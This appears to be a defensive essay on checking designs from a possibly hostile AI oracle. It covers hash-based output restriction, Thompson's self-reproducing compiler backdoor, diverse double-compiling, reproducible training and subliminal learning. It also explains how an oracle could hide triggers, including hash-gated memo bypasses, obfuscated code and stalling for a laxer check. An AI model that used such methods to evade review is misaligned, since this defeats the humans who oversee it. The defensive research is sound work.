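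Let *S* be the set of designs that pass review, and *D* the set of dangerous designs in *S*. The company chooses a number *m* and a hash function, which assigns every text a number from 0 to *m* − 1. It picks the function at random from a family that makes every text equally likely to get each number and makes the numbers of any two texts independent. The company accepts only designs in *S* with the number 0, so each design in *S* has a 1/*m* chance of remaining eligible. These functions are quick to compute, so the company can easily check the number of any design the oracle submits.

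Fischer proves that at least one dangerous design remains eligible with probability at most |*D*|/*m*, where |*D*| is the number of dangerous designs. The bound is the sum of their separate 1/*m* chances of remaining eligible. Fischer also proves that if the number of passing designs, |*S*|, is much larger than *m*, the number that remain eligible is very likely close to |*S*|/*m*.

With *m* = 2^20, each of the company's 2^40 passing designs stays eligible with probability 2^−20, so about 2^20 remain, or roughly a million. The actual number typically differs from this by about a thousand. The probability that any of the 2^10 flawed designs is among them is at most 2^10/2^20 = 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. If none is, the oracle can't submit a flawed design that passes, however capable or hostile it is, even though the company still can't tell a flawed design from a sound one.

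A larger *m* makes this safer, as long as some designs remain. With *m* = 2^30, about a thousand remain and the bound falls to one in a million. When *m* is close to |*S*|, only about one design remains, and the oracle has almost no choice. Fischer notes that the method then approximates a quantilizer that starts by treating all outputs as equally likely.

Choosing *m* is difficult because nobody knows the size of either set. Fischer has no definite method, but expects dangerous designs to be so much rarer than acceptable ones that many values would work. The oracle can also refuse to cooperate by claiming that it can't find an eligible design, and the company may then be tempted to lower *m*. At *m* = 2^10, the expected number of flawed designs that remain eligible is one, so most of the protection is gone. Fischer calls lowering *m* very dangerous and suggests comparing the answers of different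 oracles. Keeping *m* the same and drawing a new hash function is safer, but repeated draws also weaken the protection. If the oracle refuses a hundred draws in a row, waiting for one that suits it, the bound rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in ten.

The method also counts texts, and the same program can be written in many ways. A designer could keep renaming variables in an ineligible flawed program until one version was eligible. At *m* = 2^20, this would take about a million attempts on average, which a computer could make very quickly. The company could convert every design to a standard form before computing its number, so that renaming had no effect. This can't catch every rewording, because no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, as Cohen proved with another self-referential argument. Raising *m* would compensate for the extra texts, as long as flawed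 designs do not have more rewordings than sound ones, but the oracle would have to search much longer to find an eligible design.

### Common flaws and rare ones

Fischer's method depends on |*D*| being far smaller than |*S*|. Fischer defends this assumption by arguing that an output is dangerous only if somebody selected it to serve another goal, and that outputs which serve a difficult goal, such as taking over the world, are rare. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern Branwen objected that the opposite holds in security, where there are far more ways for a system to be insecure than secure and "failure is the default". A designer can therefore make a system insecure by leaving out a precaution, without adding anything harmful.

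In Gwern's example, people ask a heavily restricted oracle for a plan to cure cancer. They request dozens of plans, read them closely, inspect the oracle's internal workings, and find no sign of bad intent. They carry out the plan, and the next day find that strangers have copied the oracle and put it on the internet. The plan used a database whose default password nobody had changed. The oracle could have predicted this, but its planning left the password out because it had nothing to do with curing cancer.

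The arithmetic supports Gwern on this point. If half of the 2^40 passing designs had such a weakness, a restriction with *m* = 2^20 would leave about a million designs, and about half of those would be insecure. No value of *m* would help, because the restriction leaves the proportion roughly unchanged, so even a design chosen at random would be insecure about half the time.

Fischer accepted the distinction between adding a flaw and leaving out a precaution, but thought that removing the danger of added flaws would still be extremely useful. The remaining problem would be ordinary security against human attackers and accidents, which should be easier than security against a superintelligent opponent. Fischer also said that keeping the oracle off the internet and carrying out the plan on a separate machine would easily prevent the leak. Gwern replied that people would once have been reluctant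 to connect language models to the internet too, but had done it anyway.

Gwern added that when insecure options are so common, even a tiny amount of hostile choice could do harm. An oracle that controlled only the choice between two respectable databases could always pick the one whose users tend to leave the default password in place. Another commenter answered that this assumes the oracle can decide which choice it gets to make. Under Fischer's method, an oracle with two eligible designs left can pick either, but chance determined which two remain, and they may well use the same database. Fischer agreed with this reply, which answers the point about hostile choice but not the one about omissions, since both designs may have the weakness.

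The two arguments therefore apply to different flaws. Another commenter asked about a backdoor that works only through a compiler bug combined with a timing fault in the hardware. Fischer answered that such backdoors should be very rare among all valid implementations, and random selection looks well suited to flaws like that. It does nothing about a default password. But a weakness that half of all designs share will also turn up in designs by honest authors, so reviewers have a good chance of learning about it from past incidents. They can then add a requirement against it, such as a rule that nobody can edit the list of approved accounts with a default password. Neither remedy covers the most troubling case, a common flaw that reviewers have never recognized.

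### Whether people can check such designs at all

All of this assumes that a reviewer can at least tell which designs perform the required task. In the comments, Fischer conceded that the method is useful only to the extent that checking an output is easier than producing it. People who work on AI safety disagree about the extent to which checking is easier.

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't check the most important outputs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. He calls these outputs "pivotal", meaning powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. He reasons that if people can't already carry out such a plan themselves, it must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and they haven't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. He concludes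 that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and can safely save the world once people have checked it. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", citing experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Christiano also rejected the idea that everything depends on one decisive act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research or convincing demonstrations of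 risk. Christiano expects these systems to become useful for proposing and critiquing ideas well before they are catastrophically dangerous. Reviewers would then check smaller pieces of work with help from AI.

Experience in research and development is good evidence that people can recognize work they could not produce themselves. It is weaker evidence about hostile designers, because most researchers are trying to get things right, and few have searched through thousands of variations for a mistake that referees will miss. Checking that something works is also easier than checking that it does nothing else. The people in Yudkowsky's example could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, but they would not know that the gas inside might be poisonous.

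Yudkowsky's argument concerns predicting all the effects of an output, which a sound reviewer doesn't need to do. If every payment order must pass the lookup in the approved list, the reviewer can ignore any new idea the oracle used in the classifier. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human in a very simple setting such as tic-tac-toe, and comparing two account numbers is about that simple. The argument applies much more strongly to an agent whose job is to run the whole company well, because nobody can write that requirement in a form a reviewer could check.

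## Compilers that add hidden code, and how to detect them

A company that has approved the control program's source code still depends on the oracle's compiler, which could omit the approved-list lookup from the executable. Reading the compiler's source code and recompiling the compiler would not rule this out. Thompson (1984) explained why in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

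### Thompson's argument

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. Such programs exist for the same reason that a payment agent can contain its own text without reading its files. Thompson pointed out that another program can easily write one. He also noted that the self-printing program can include any amount of extra material, which it prints along with the rest.

The second stage shows how a compiler can keep doing something that is no longer written out in its source. The C compiler is itself a C program, so an existing compiler translates the source of the next one. In C, "\n" stands for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to turn it into a number. The compiler's source did this with a line that amounted to "for \n, output \n". The line doesn't give the number, but it works because the executable that translates it already contains the number.

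Thompson then supposed that somebody wanted to add "\v" for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects a source that uses "\v", so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the source once, compiles it, and installs the result. After that, the source can use "\v" in place of 11, and every later compiler gets the number from the one before it. Somebody who read the whole source would not find the number.

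In the third stage, Thompson altered the compiler so that when it translated the Unix login program, it added code that accepted either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration. When the compiler translated its own source, this one used the self-printing technique to insert both alterations into the new compiler. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the executable, and removed both alterations from the source. Every compiler that people then built from the clean source with that executable still contained the alterations, and the login program still accepted the extra password.

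Thompson had read about the possibility in an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, but could no longer find the document, a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) quotes their warning that a trap door in the Multics compiler could "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled".

Thompson's own code became widely known only decades later. In March 2023 he told an audience that he still had it and that nobody had ever asked to see it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked for it and published it with notes on every part in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code, written no later than 1975, is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. From the same clean source, an unaltered compiler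 produced an executable of 10,724 bytes, and the altered one produced 12,918 bytes.

Cox also reconstructed what happened when Thompson let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the altered compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug was adding an extra zero byte to a piece of text in every generation. The group eventually broke the part that copied the alterations and ended up with a clean compiler. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody detected the attack, but later corrected this on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which quotes Thompson as unsure whether the group ever realized what was happening. The discovery should give a reviewer little reassurance, because a careful designer would find such a bug by comparing two generations, and the version Cox ran does not have it.

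### What follows for a reviewer

Reading and fully understanding a compiler's source code is no evidence that the executable supposedly built from it does what the source specifies, because the same source can accompany a clean executable or an altered one. Recompiling the source with that executable does not help either. In Cox's simulation, the altered compiler soon reproduced itself byte for byte from the clean source. Thompson concluded that people can't protect themselves against untrusted code by examining its source, however thoroughly they do it. He added that he could have altered other tools that handle programs, or even a processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, where detection would be harder still.

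The argument does not rule out detection, because the hidden code is in the executable and somebody who read all the machine instructions could find it. Wheeler considers this impractical for industrial compilers, which are very large and change often. The program that displays the instructions may also be altered, as it was in Thompson's demonstration.

Such an attack can also fail without anyone trying to stop it, because the altered compiler has to recognize its target. Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, so it would have stopped working if somebody had rewritten them. Wheeler notes that an attacker can compensate by looking for many different patterns. The oracle in the payment example has an easier task because it wrote both the compiler and the control program, so it knows which lines to look for.

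If the control program is in a common language, the company's simplest protection is to use a compiler that didn't come from the oracle. That compiler could have hidden code too. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to the developers' apps. Wheeler cites a security firm's estimate that this affected more than 4,000 apps. But a compiler that predates the oracle is unlikely to contain code aimed at this particular agent. The company needs another solution if the design depends on the oracle's compiler, perhaps because the oracle invented the language it is written in.

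### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a test for hidden code of this kind in a short message in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling and worked it out in a 2005 conference paper and the 2009 dissertation. Besides *E* and *S*, the company needs *P*, the source of the parent, which is the compiler that the oracle says it used to build *E*. Often *P* and *S* are the same, because many compilers compile themselves, and the 2005 paper covered only this case. The test has three steps:

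1. Compile *P* with a second compiler *T* that has nothing to do with the oracle. Call the result *X*.
2. Use *X* to compile *S*. Call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *E*, bit for bit.

*X* and the oracle's parent compiler will contain different instructions because different compilers translated them. They may even run on different kinds of processor. But both are translations of *P*, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to using two compilers to translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The executables differ, but both print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so *X* and the parent should produce the same executable when they compile *S*. If *E* has hidden code that is not in *S*, *Y* will differ from *E* unless *T* caused the same hidden code to appear in *Y*.

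Wheeler wrote the argument as a formal proof, using one program to find the steps and another to check them. One theorem is that if *Y* and *E* are identical, *E* corresponds to *S*, meaning that *E* always behaves as *S* specifies when the machine running it works correctly. The theorem assumes that the company carried out the steps as described, that *T* translates *P* correctly, and that *P* describes a compiler that translates *S* correctly. In particular, neither *T* nor the computers and tools used in the test may contain hidden code that affects these two compilations. *T* may contain other malicious code, since that would not change the result.

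A further theorem states that *Y* and *E* will be identical if the oracle really built *E* from *P* and *S* as it says. The theorem also assumes that the compiler *P* describes is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and that *P* doesn't rely on anything the language leaves undefined. *T* need not be deterministic. A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the reason may be innocent. If the first theorem's assumptions hold, the test never leads to a false acceptance, but it can lead to false rejections.

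Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The first was tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used GCC as the method's second compiler. The results did not match at first, and Wheeler traced the difference to two faults in tcc. It mishandled certain small numbers, and it left two bytes of some constants unset, so whatever was in memory ended up in the output. The results matched after small changes to tcc's source that avoided both faults.

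The next two were Lisp compilers by a researcher named Goerigk, one correct and one with hidden code. Only the correct one passed. For the altered one, a list of the differences showed that it compared its input with the pattern of a login program.

The last test was on GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler. This test also failed at first. GCC's build process stored the name of the working directory in the executable, so Wheeler had to reuse the same name. The build process also failed to recompile one of GCC's own libraries, although the documentation said it would, so the executable mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the build process, the results were identical.

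These tests show that the method works on an industrial-sized compiler, and that a company should expect false alarms. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a hostile designer, because Wheeler already knew that the only altered compiler in them had been altered.

The test compares *Y* with *E*, and the compilers that produced these should both be translations of *P*. It doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same executable, as people often think, and they almost never do. The company has two reasons not to use *T* for everything. *T* may be slow or lack features, since it only has to compile *P*. More importantly, the company would then depend entirely on *T*, just as it had depended on *E*. With the test, an attacker has to alter both *T* and *E* in matching ways, and the company can choose *T* after the oracle has delivered its design. It can also repeat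 the test with several compilers, or write one itself and keep it secret. The test looks for deliberate alterations, which are very unlikely to arise in *T* by accident. Wheeler makes this point in answer to an objection from N-version programming, where separately written programs often share mistakes.

An old compiler is a good choice for *T* when the designer is a very capable AI system, because nobody could have prepared it for this oracle's work. It must still be able to compile *P*. Wheeler used an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler couldn't compile several newer ones. The company could require the oracle to write *P* in a plain, standard form of a common language, and reject the design if it doesn't.

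A pass does not show that the source is harmless. If *S* openly contains an instruction to drop the lookup, *E* will drop it too, and the two will still correspond. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio. In 2016, programmers discovered that one version was quietly inserting calls that reported on use into the programs it compiled. The test would typically not catch this. The reviewer still has to read both *S* and *P*, but after a pass, that reading is evidence about what runs.

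The company also has to repeat the test for new versions. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts self-copying code into the source of the second version and removes it from the source of the third. The second version still passes the hidden code on to the third, and somebody who read only the first and third sources would miss it.

### Rebuilding software from source

Diverse double-compiling depends on reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same executable. Many programs aren't reproducible because their executables record the time of compilation, a directory name or the user's name. In Cox's simulation, two copies of the altered compiler differed only because one file was called "ccevil.c" and the other "cc.c".

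Reproducible builds are becoming a normal requirement. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* announced that Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, no longer accepts new packages into the collection that becomes its next release unless they can be reproduced. Debian also blocks updates that make an existing package impossible to reproduce. More than 98 percent of the builds for that release were already reproducible at the time, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

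If the payment agent's control program has a reproducible build, several people can compile it independently and check that the company's copy matches theirs. This detects tampering that happens after compilation, but not Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same altered compiler, because they will all get the same altered executable.

Bootstrappable builds address that problem by reducing the amount of ready-made machine code that a build starts from. People begin with a program small enough to read in its executable form, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Since 2022, the Linux system Guix has been able to start from a program of 357 bytes. The Go project follows a related rule, which Cox explains: each version of its compiler can be built from an earlier one, back to a version written in C, so no version has to compile itself.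 A suspicious user can repeat all of these builds, but still needs a C compiler for the first one.

The two approaches work well together. GNU Mes is a small C compiler intended as an early link in such chains. Its developers applied diverse double-compiling to it, the first public use Wheeler knows of outside the dissertation's experiments. They compiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that it adds only limited confidence, because the systems shared so many components.

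All of these methods assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In principle, diverse double-compiling could apply to chips too, with the chip's design as the source and the finished chip as the executable. Files are quick to compare, but nobody has a reliable way to establish that two chips are the same. Chips have small random defects, and researchers have shown that somebody at the factory could add a harmful circuit as small as a single logic gate. Wheeler adds that contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing exactly what the factory puts on the chip. X-ray methods that image a chip without damaging it may eventually help. Even then, a check would cover only the chip examined, so the company would have to check the one in its own server.

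### Training as a kind of compilation

The classifier in the payment agent raises the same question. Training produces its weights from a recipe and data, much as a compiler produces an executable from source code. If the oracle delivers a recipe, a set of labeled invoices and the finished weights, reading the recipe and invoices provides no evidence about the weights unless the company can show that the weights were produced from them.

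The natural check is to run the training again and compare the weights. Usually they will not match, even if the oracle was honest, because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the next 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. The rounding differences build up over a long run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs that differ only in such effects produce meaningfully different models.

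The company could accept weights that are close to its own, but this leaves room for deliberate changes. In proof-of-learning, which works this way, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals along with the data used in between, and a verifier repeats some of the intervals and checks that the results are close. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later work showed that a dishonest trainer can produce records that pass with less work than honest training takes.

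Training can be repeated exactly if the software fixes the order of every operation. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can lower the speed by up to 37.9 percent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Deterministic training usually means only that the same machines give the same result each time, so a reviewer with different hardware may still get different weights.

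Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues removed that restriction for a small language model with 1.6 billion weights in *OPEN-1B* (September 2026). Anyone can repeat any of the model's 80,957 training steps on Nvidia, Apple or ordinary processors and get exactly the same bits. The training software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, rounds in the same way, and computes each random number directly from a starting number (the seed) and a position. It also fixes the order of the training data, however many machines take part. The team published the data, the saved weights from every hundredth step and a short fingerprint of the state after each step.

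This made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 processors. Partly for this reason, they trained on a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on most tests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers the related problem of getting identical answers from a finished model, and calls exact reproducibility an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. The evidence supports this, but *OVIG* (2026) still describes exact repetition as hard to deploy in training systems optimized for speed.

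Checking takes a lot of work too. At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured, one of their processors would need more than two years to repeat the run. They therefore propose that many people each check a few steps. Together, the checks have to cover nearly every step, because one person who repeated 1,000 steps chosen at random would miss a single step falsified by the trainer about 98.8 percent of the time. Missing one step may matter, since Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to add a backdoor.

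The check also depends on the software that runs it. Donaghy and colleagues describe their library of reproducible operations as proprietary. A reviewer who uses it to check their training is in a similar position to someone who recompiles a suspect compiler with itself. Because the library's results are supposed to be exact, an independent team could write its own version and compare the results, much as Wheeler proposed for compilers.

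Other groups are looking for checks that need less computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behavior during training with occasional repetition of parts of the run. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and report that it adds little work for the trainer and that more checks can raise the probability of catching a bad run. Cryptographers are also developing ways for a trainer to prove that it followed a stated procedure without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that prototypes have begun to appear, but that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single use of a finished model.

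For a classifier as small as the one in the payment agent, an easier option is for the company to discard the oracle's weights and train the network itself, with its own software and a seed it chose. The company should choose the seed because a designer who controls the randomness in training can use it to place a backdoor. The company then knows where the weights came from, but it still has to judge the training recipe and the data, as it had to judge the compiler's source after diverse double-compiling.

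### Data that looks harmless

Judging data can be much harder than judging source code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it produce unrelated material that never mentioned the trait, such as continuations of lists of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on this material. The student sometimes acquired the trait and showed it even when nobody had asked about its favorite animal. For example, it might begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

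Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open model from Alibaba. Another group found it in a Google model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of adjusting a model by training a small set of added weights. If this is right, the company could avoid the problem by training without LoRA. But OpenAI does not publish how its service adjusts models, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results, where the effect was most reliable.

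Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, so it is not limited to language models and might occur in an invoice classifier too. The experiments show that a person can read every line of a training set and not see what a model will learn from it. Nobody knows what to look for in a list of numbers, whereas a reviewer of the compiler's source at least knows what an instruction to skip the lookup would look like.

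Hidden tendencies can also persist when an AI system produces its own successors, as Thompson's alterations did. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that misleading test tasks can cause later versions of some self-modifying coding agents to write insecure code, often even after further rounds with clean tasks.

The company can avoid some of this risk by training a classifier on its own records instead of data the oracle generated. It has years of invoices and its clerks' decisions about which to pay. A classifier trained on these records may be less accurate than one trained on examples the oracle designed, but the oracle will have had no chance to put anything into the records.

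## Program obfuscation: code that can be read but not understood

A company that has matched the executable to the source still has to understand the source, and a single line can make that infeasible. Suppose the oracle's control program applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into 256 bits, to the memo field of every invoice. If the result equals a value stored in the program, the agent pays the account on the invoice without checking the approved list. A programmer can see what the line does but can't feasibly work out which memo triggers the payment.

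Cryptographers design some functions to be one-way. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can quickly calculate *f*(*x*) from *x*, but no efficient algorithm given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has more than a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

If the hash function has no weakness, an ordinary computer can do no better than try one memo after another. Each try succeeds with probability 2^−256, so the search takes about 2^256 (10^77) tries on average. A supercomputer that made 10^18 tries a second would need more than 10^51 years. A large quantum computer would in theory need about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach. These figures assume that the memo is unpredictable. If the designer chose a six-digit number, the reviewer could find it within a million tries, which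 takes less than a second.

The reviewer may not even be able to tell whether any memo works. Suppose the program uses a pseudorandom generator *G* instead of the hash function. *G* stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. One version stores 256 random bits. There are only 2^128 seeds, so the chance that any of them produces the stored value is at most 2^128/2^256 = 2^−128. This version is almost certainly safe. Another version stores *G*(*s*) for a seed *s* that the designer keeps. A reviewer who could tell the two versions apart could also tell *G*'s output from random bits.

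The company can reject both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Login programs contain similar tests because they store hashes of passwords, and the oracle might present the line as protection for some maintenance function. But the reviewer can at least see the test and ask what it is for. Cryptographic obfuscation could hide that the test exists.

### Virtual black boxes

An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs. The new version must compute the same function as the old one, and may be longer and slower only by a polynomial factor. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, work they first presented in 2001, defined what it would mean for the new version to hide everything else. Under their definition, an obfuscator *O* provides a virtual black box if, for every efficient algorithm *A* that reads the code, there is an efficient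 algorithm *S* that can only run the program on inputs of its choice, and

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*P* = 1]|

is negligible for every program *P*. Here *S*^*P* means that *S* sends inputs to *P* and sees the outputs. A reviewer with the full text of such a program would learn nothing that a tester could not.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for all programs, that having the code reveals no more than running it would. Pick two random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long. Let *C* be a program that outputs β on input α and all zeros on every other input. Let *D* be a program that takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has code for both can feed *C* to *D* and get 1, even if both are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change what they compute. If they replace *C* with a program that always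 outputs zeros, *D* outputs 0. A tester who can only send inputs would have to guess α to notice the difference, with about a 2^−*k* chance of success per guess.

*C* and *D* can be combined into a single program, with one extra input bit that selects between them. Any code that computes this combined program leaks information about it. The proof is harder for circuits, because an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues use encryption to solve this problem. Their strongest version gives a family of programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent program, although queries alone reveal practically nothing about it.

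This result does little to help the reviewer. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it doesn't show that an ordinary payment program has to leak information. Virtual black boxes are possible for some restricted classes of programs. Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, showed how to obfuscate programs that run a calculation on the input and compare the result with a stored target. The hash test is a simple example. If the target is unpredictable enough, a reader learns neither the target nor the calculation.

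Barak and colleagues also asked whether Rice's theorem has a counterpart for finite circuits. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioral property by reading circuits, another can decide it just by querying them. If so, efficient algorithms that must work on every circuit could decide no more by reading circuits than by testing them. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they disproved a broader conjecture that also covers algorithms that need to be right only about certain circuits. They left the original conjecture open.

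### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It guarantees only that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart noticeably better than by guessing.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, illustrate the idea with the polynomial (*x* + *y*)^16 − (*x* − *y*)^16, which can also be written as a sum of eight terms starting with 32*x*^15*y*. If everyone had to expand their polynomials into this standard form before sharing them, a reader could not tell how the author had first written them. For polynomials with many variables, the expanded form can be far too long to write down. In place of a standard form, an indistinguishability obfuscator produces a random version of a program that looks the same whichever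 equivalent program it came from.

A dishonest designer can use this definition to hide a secret trigger, even though it does not apply directly to a safe agent and one with a trigger, which compute different functions. The argument uses three agents, padded with idle instructions to the same size: one with no test, one that compares *G*(memo) with 256 random bits, and one that compares *G*(memo) with *G*(*s*). Almost certainly, no memo passes the test against random bits, so the first two agents behave identically and their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The second and third agents differ only in the stored value. Anyone who could tell their obfuscated versions apart could also tell *G*'s output from random bits, by putting the string in question into the program and obfuscating it.

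It follows that the obfuscated agent with no test is indistinguishable from the obfuscated agent with a working trigger, so no efficient reviewer, human or AI, can accept one noticeably more often than the other. This is much stronger than Rice's theorem, because it applies to a specific pair of finite programs and not only to the class of all programs. But unlike Rice's theorem, it assumes that *G* is secure and that somebody has a working obfuscator.

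### A program that contains a key nobody can extract

A single stored value is not enough for many purposes. Suppose the agent may pay a large invoice only with an approval code from the finance director. Each invoice number *x* has its own code, *F_K*(*x*), where *F* is a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random strings without the secret key *K*. The agent has to recognize valid codes, but if *K* appears in its source, anyone who reads the source can produce codes for every invoice.

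Cryptographers solve this with a puncturable pseudorandom function. Lecture slides from Purdue University define it by three algorithms. The first generates a key *K*, the second evaluates the function, and the third uses *K* and an input *x′* to produce a punctured key *K*{*x′*}. The punctured key gives the right output on every input except *x′*, and the function's output at *x′* still looks random to someone who has the punctured key.

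A common construction uses a tree with *K* as the value at the top. A pseudorandom generator expands *K* to twice its length, and the two halves become the values of the left and right branches, which the generator expands and splits in turn. The bits of the invoice number determine whether to go left or right at each level, and the value at the bottom is the output. For 64-bit numbers, the punctured key consists of the 64 values that lie just beside the path to *x′*. The path to any other number passes through one of these values, which is enough to compute that number's output.

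The agent accepts a code *c* for invoice *x* if *f*(*c*) = *f*(*F_K*(*x*)), where *f* is one-way. The company obfuscates this program. Suppose a thief could read the result and produce a valid code for an invoice number *x′* chosen in advance. The proof that this is infeasible changes the program in stages:

1. Replace *K* with *K*{*x′*}, and store the value *f*(*F_K*(*x′*)) for use when invoice *x′* arrives. The program's behavior is the same on every input. After padding, the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, so the thief must succeed about as often as before.
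2. Replace the stored value with *f*(*r*) for a random string *r*. Because *F_K*(*x′*) looks random to anyone with the punctured key, the thief's success rate again barely changes.
3. The thief now has *f*(*r*) for a random *r* and has to find an input to *f* that gives it. This means inverting a one-way function.

A thief who could forge a code from the original program could therefore break one of the cryptographic tools it is built from. The altered programs exist only in the proof. The original program still contains all of *K*, and keys are not part of the definition of iO. An ordinary digital signature would do for this task, but the same method works for secrets in many other programs. Researchers have also used it to prove that some small circuits cannot be defended against backdoors.

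### From candidates to theorems

For twelve years after the definition, nobody had a plausible general construction. Garg, Gentry and colleagues outlined the first in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all Circuits* (2013). They rewrote a circuit as a long product of matrices, added random factors that cancel in the full product, and hid the entries so that a user could do little except multiply the matrices in the intended order. The hiding relied on a new tool called multilinear maps. Over several years of attacks and repairs, many of the new assumptions turned out to be false.

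The turning point was Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which cryptographers published at a major conference in 2021. It gives a construction that is secure if four problems are hard, all of which researchers had studied for other reasons:

- Learning with errors (LWE). Somebody publishes many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a prime, with a small error in each. The assumption is that the results look random.
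- Learning parity with noise (LPN). This is similar, except that most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- A problem about pairings, a kind of multiplication on certain groups that cryptographers build from elliptic curves. Given *g^x* and *g^y*, no efficient algorithm can tell *g^xy* from a random element.
- A pseudorandom generator so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

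The theorem assumes these problems are subexponentially hard, meaning they resist even attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The same team later proved the result without LWE, using a related pairing assumption. A large quantum computer would break both versions, because it could solve the pairing problem.

Replacing the pairings has proved difficult. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, review several proposals based on LWE with extra hints published alongside the equations. Researchers have found attacks on or counterexamples to all of these assumptions. Hsieh and colleagues propose a new assumption that avoids the known weaknesses, but researchers have had little time to test it. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, show that, given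 LWE, a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would be enough to build one for all circuits. They still call the existence of iO that resists quantum computers the field's main open question.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so some researchers have worked on obfuscating Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) do this under weaker hardness assumptions than earlier work. Their guarantee covers a pair of machines only if a certain formal system can prove the two equivalent.

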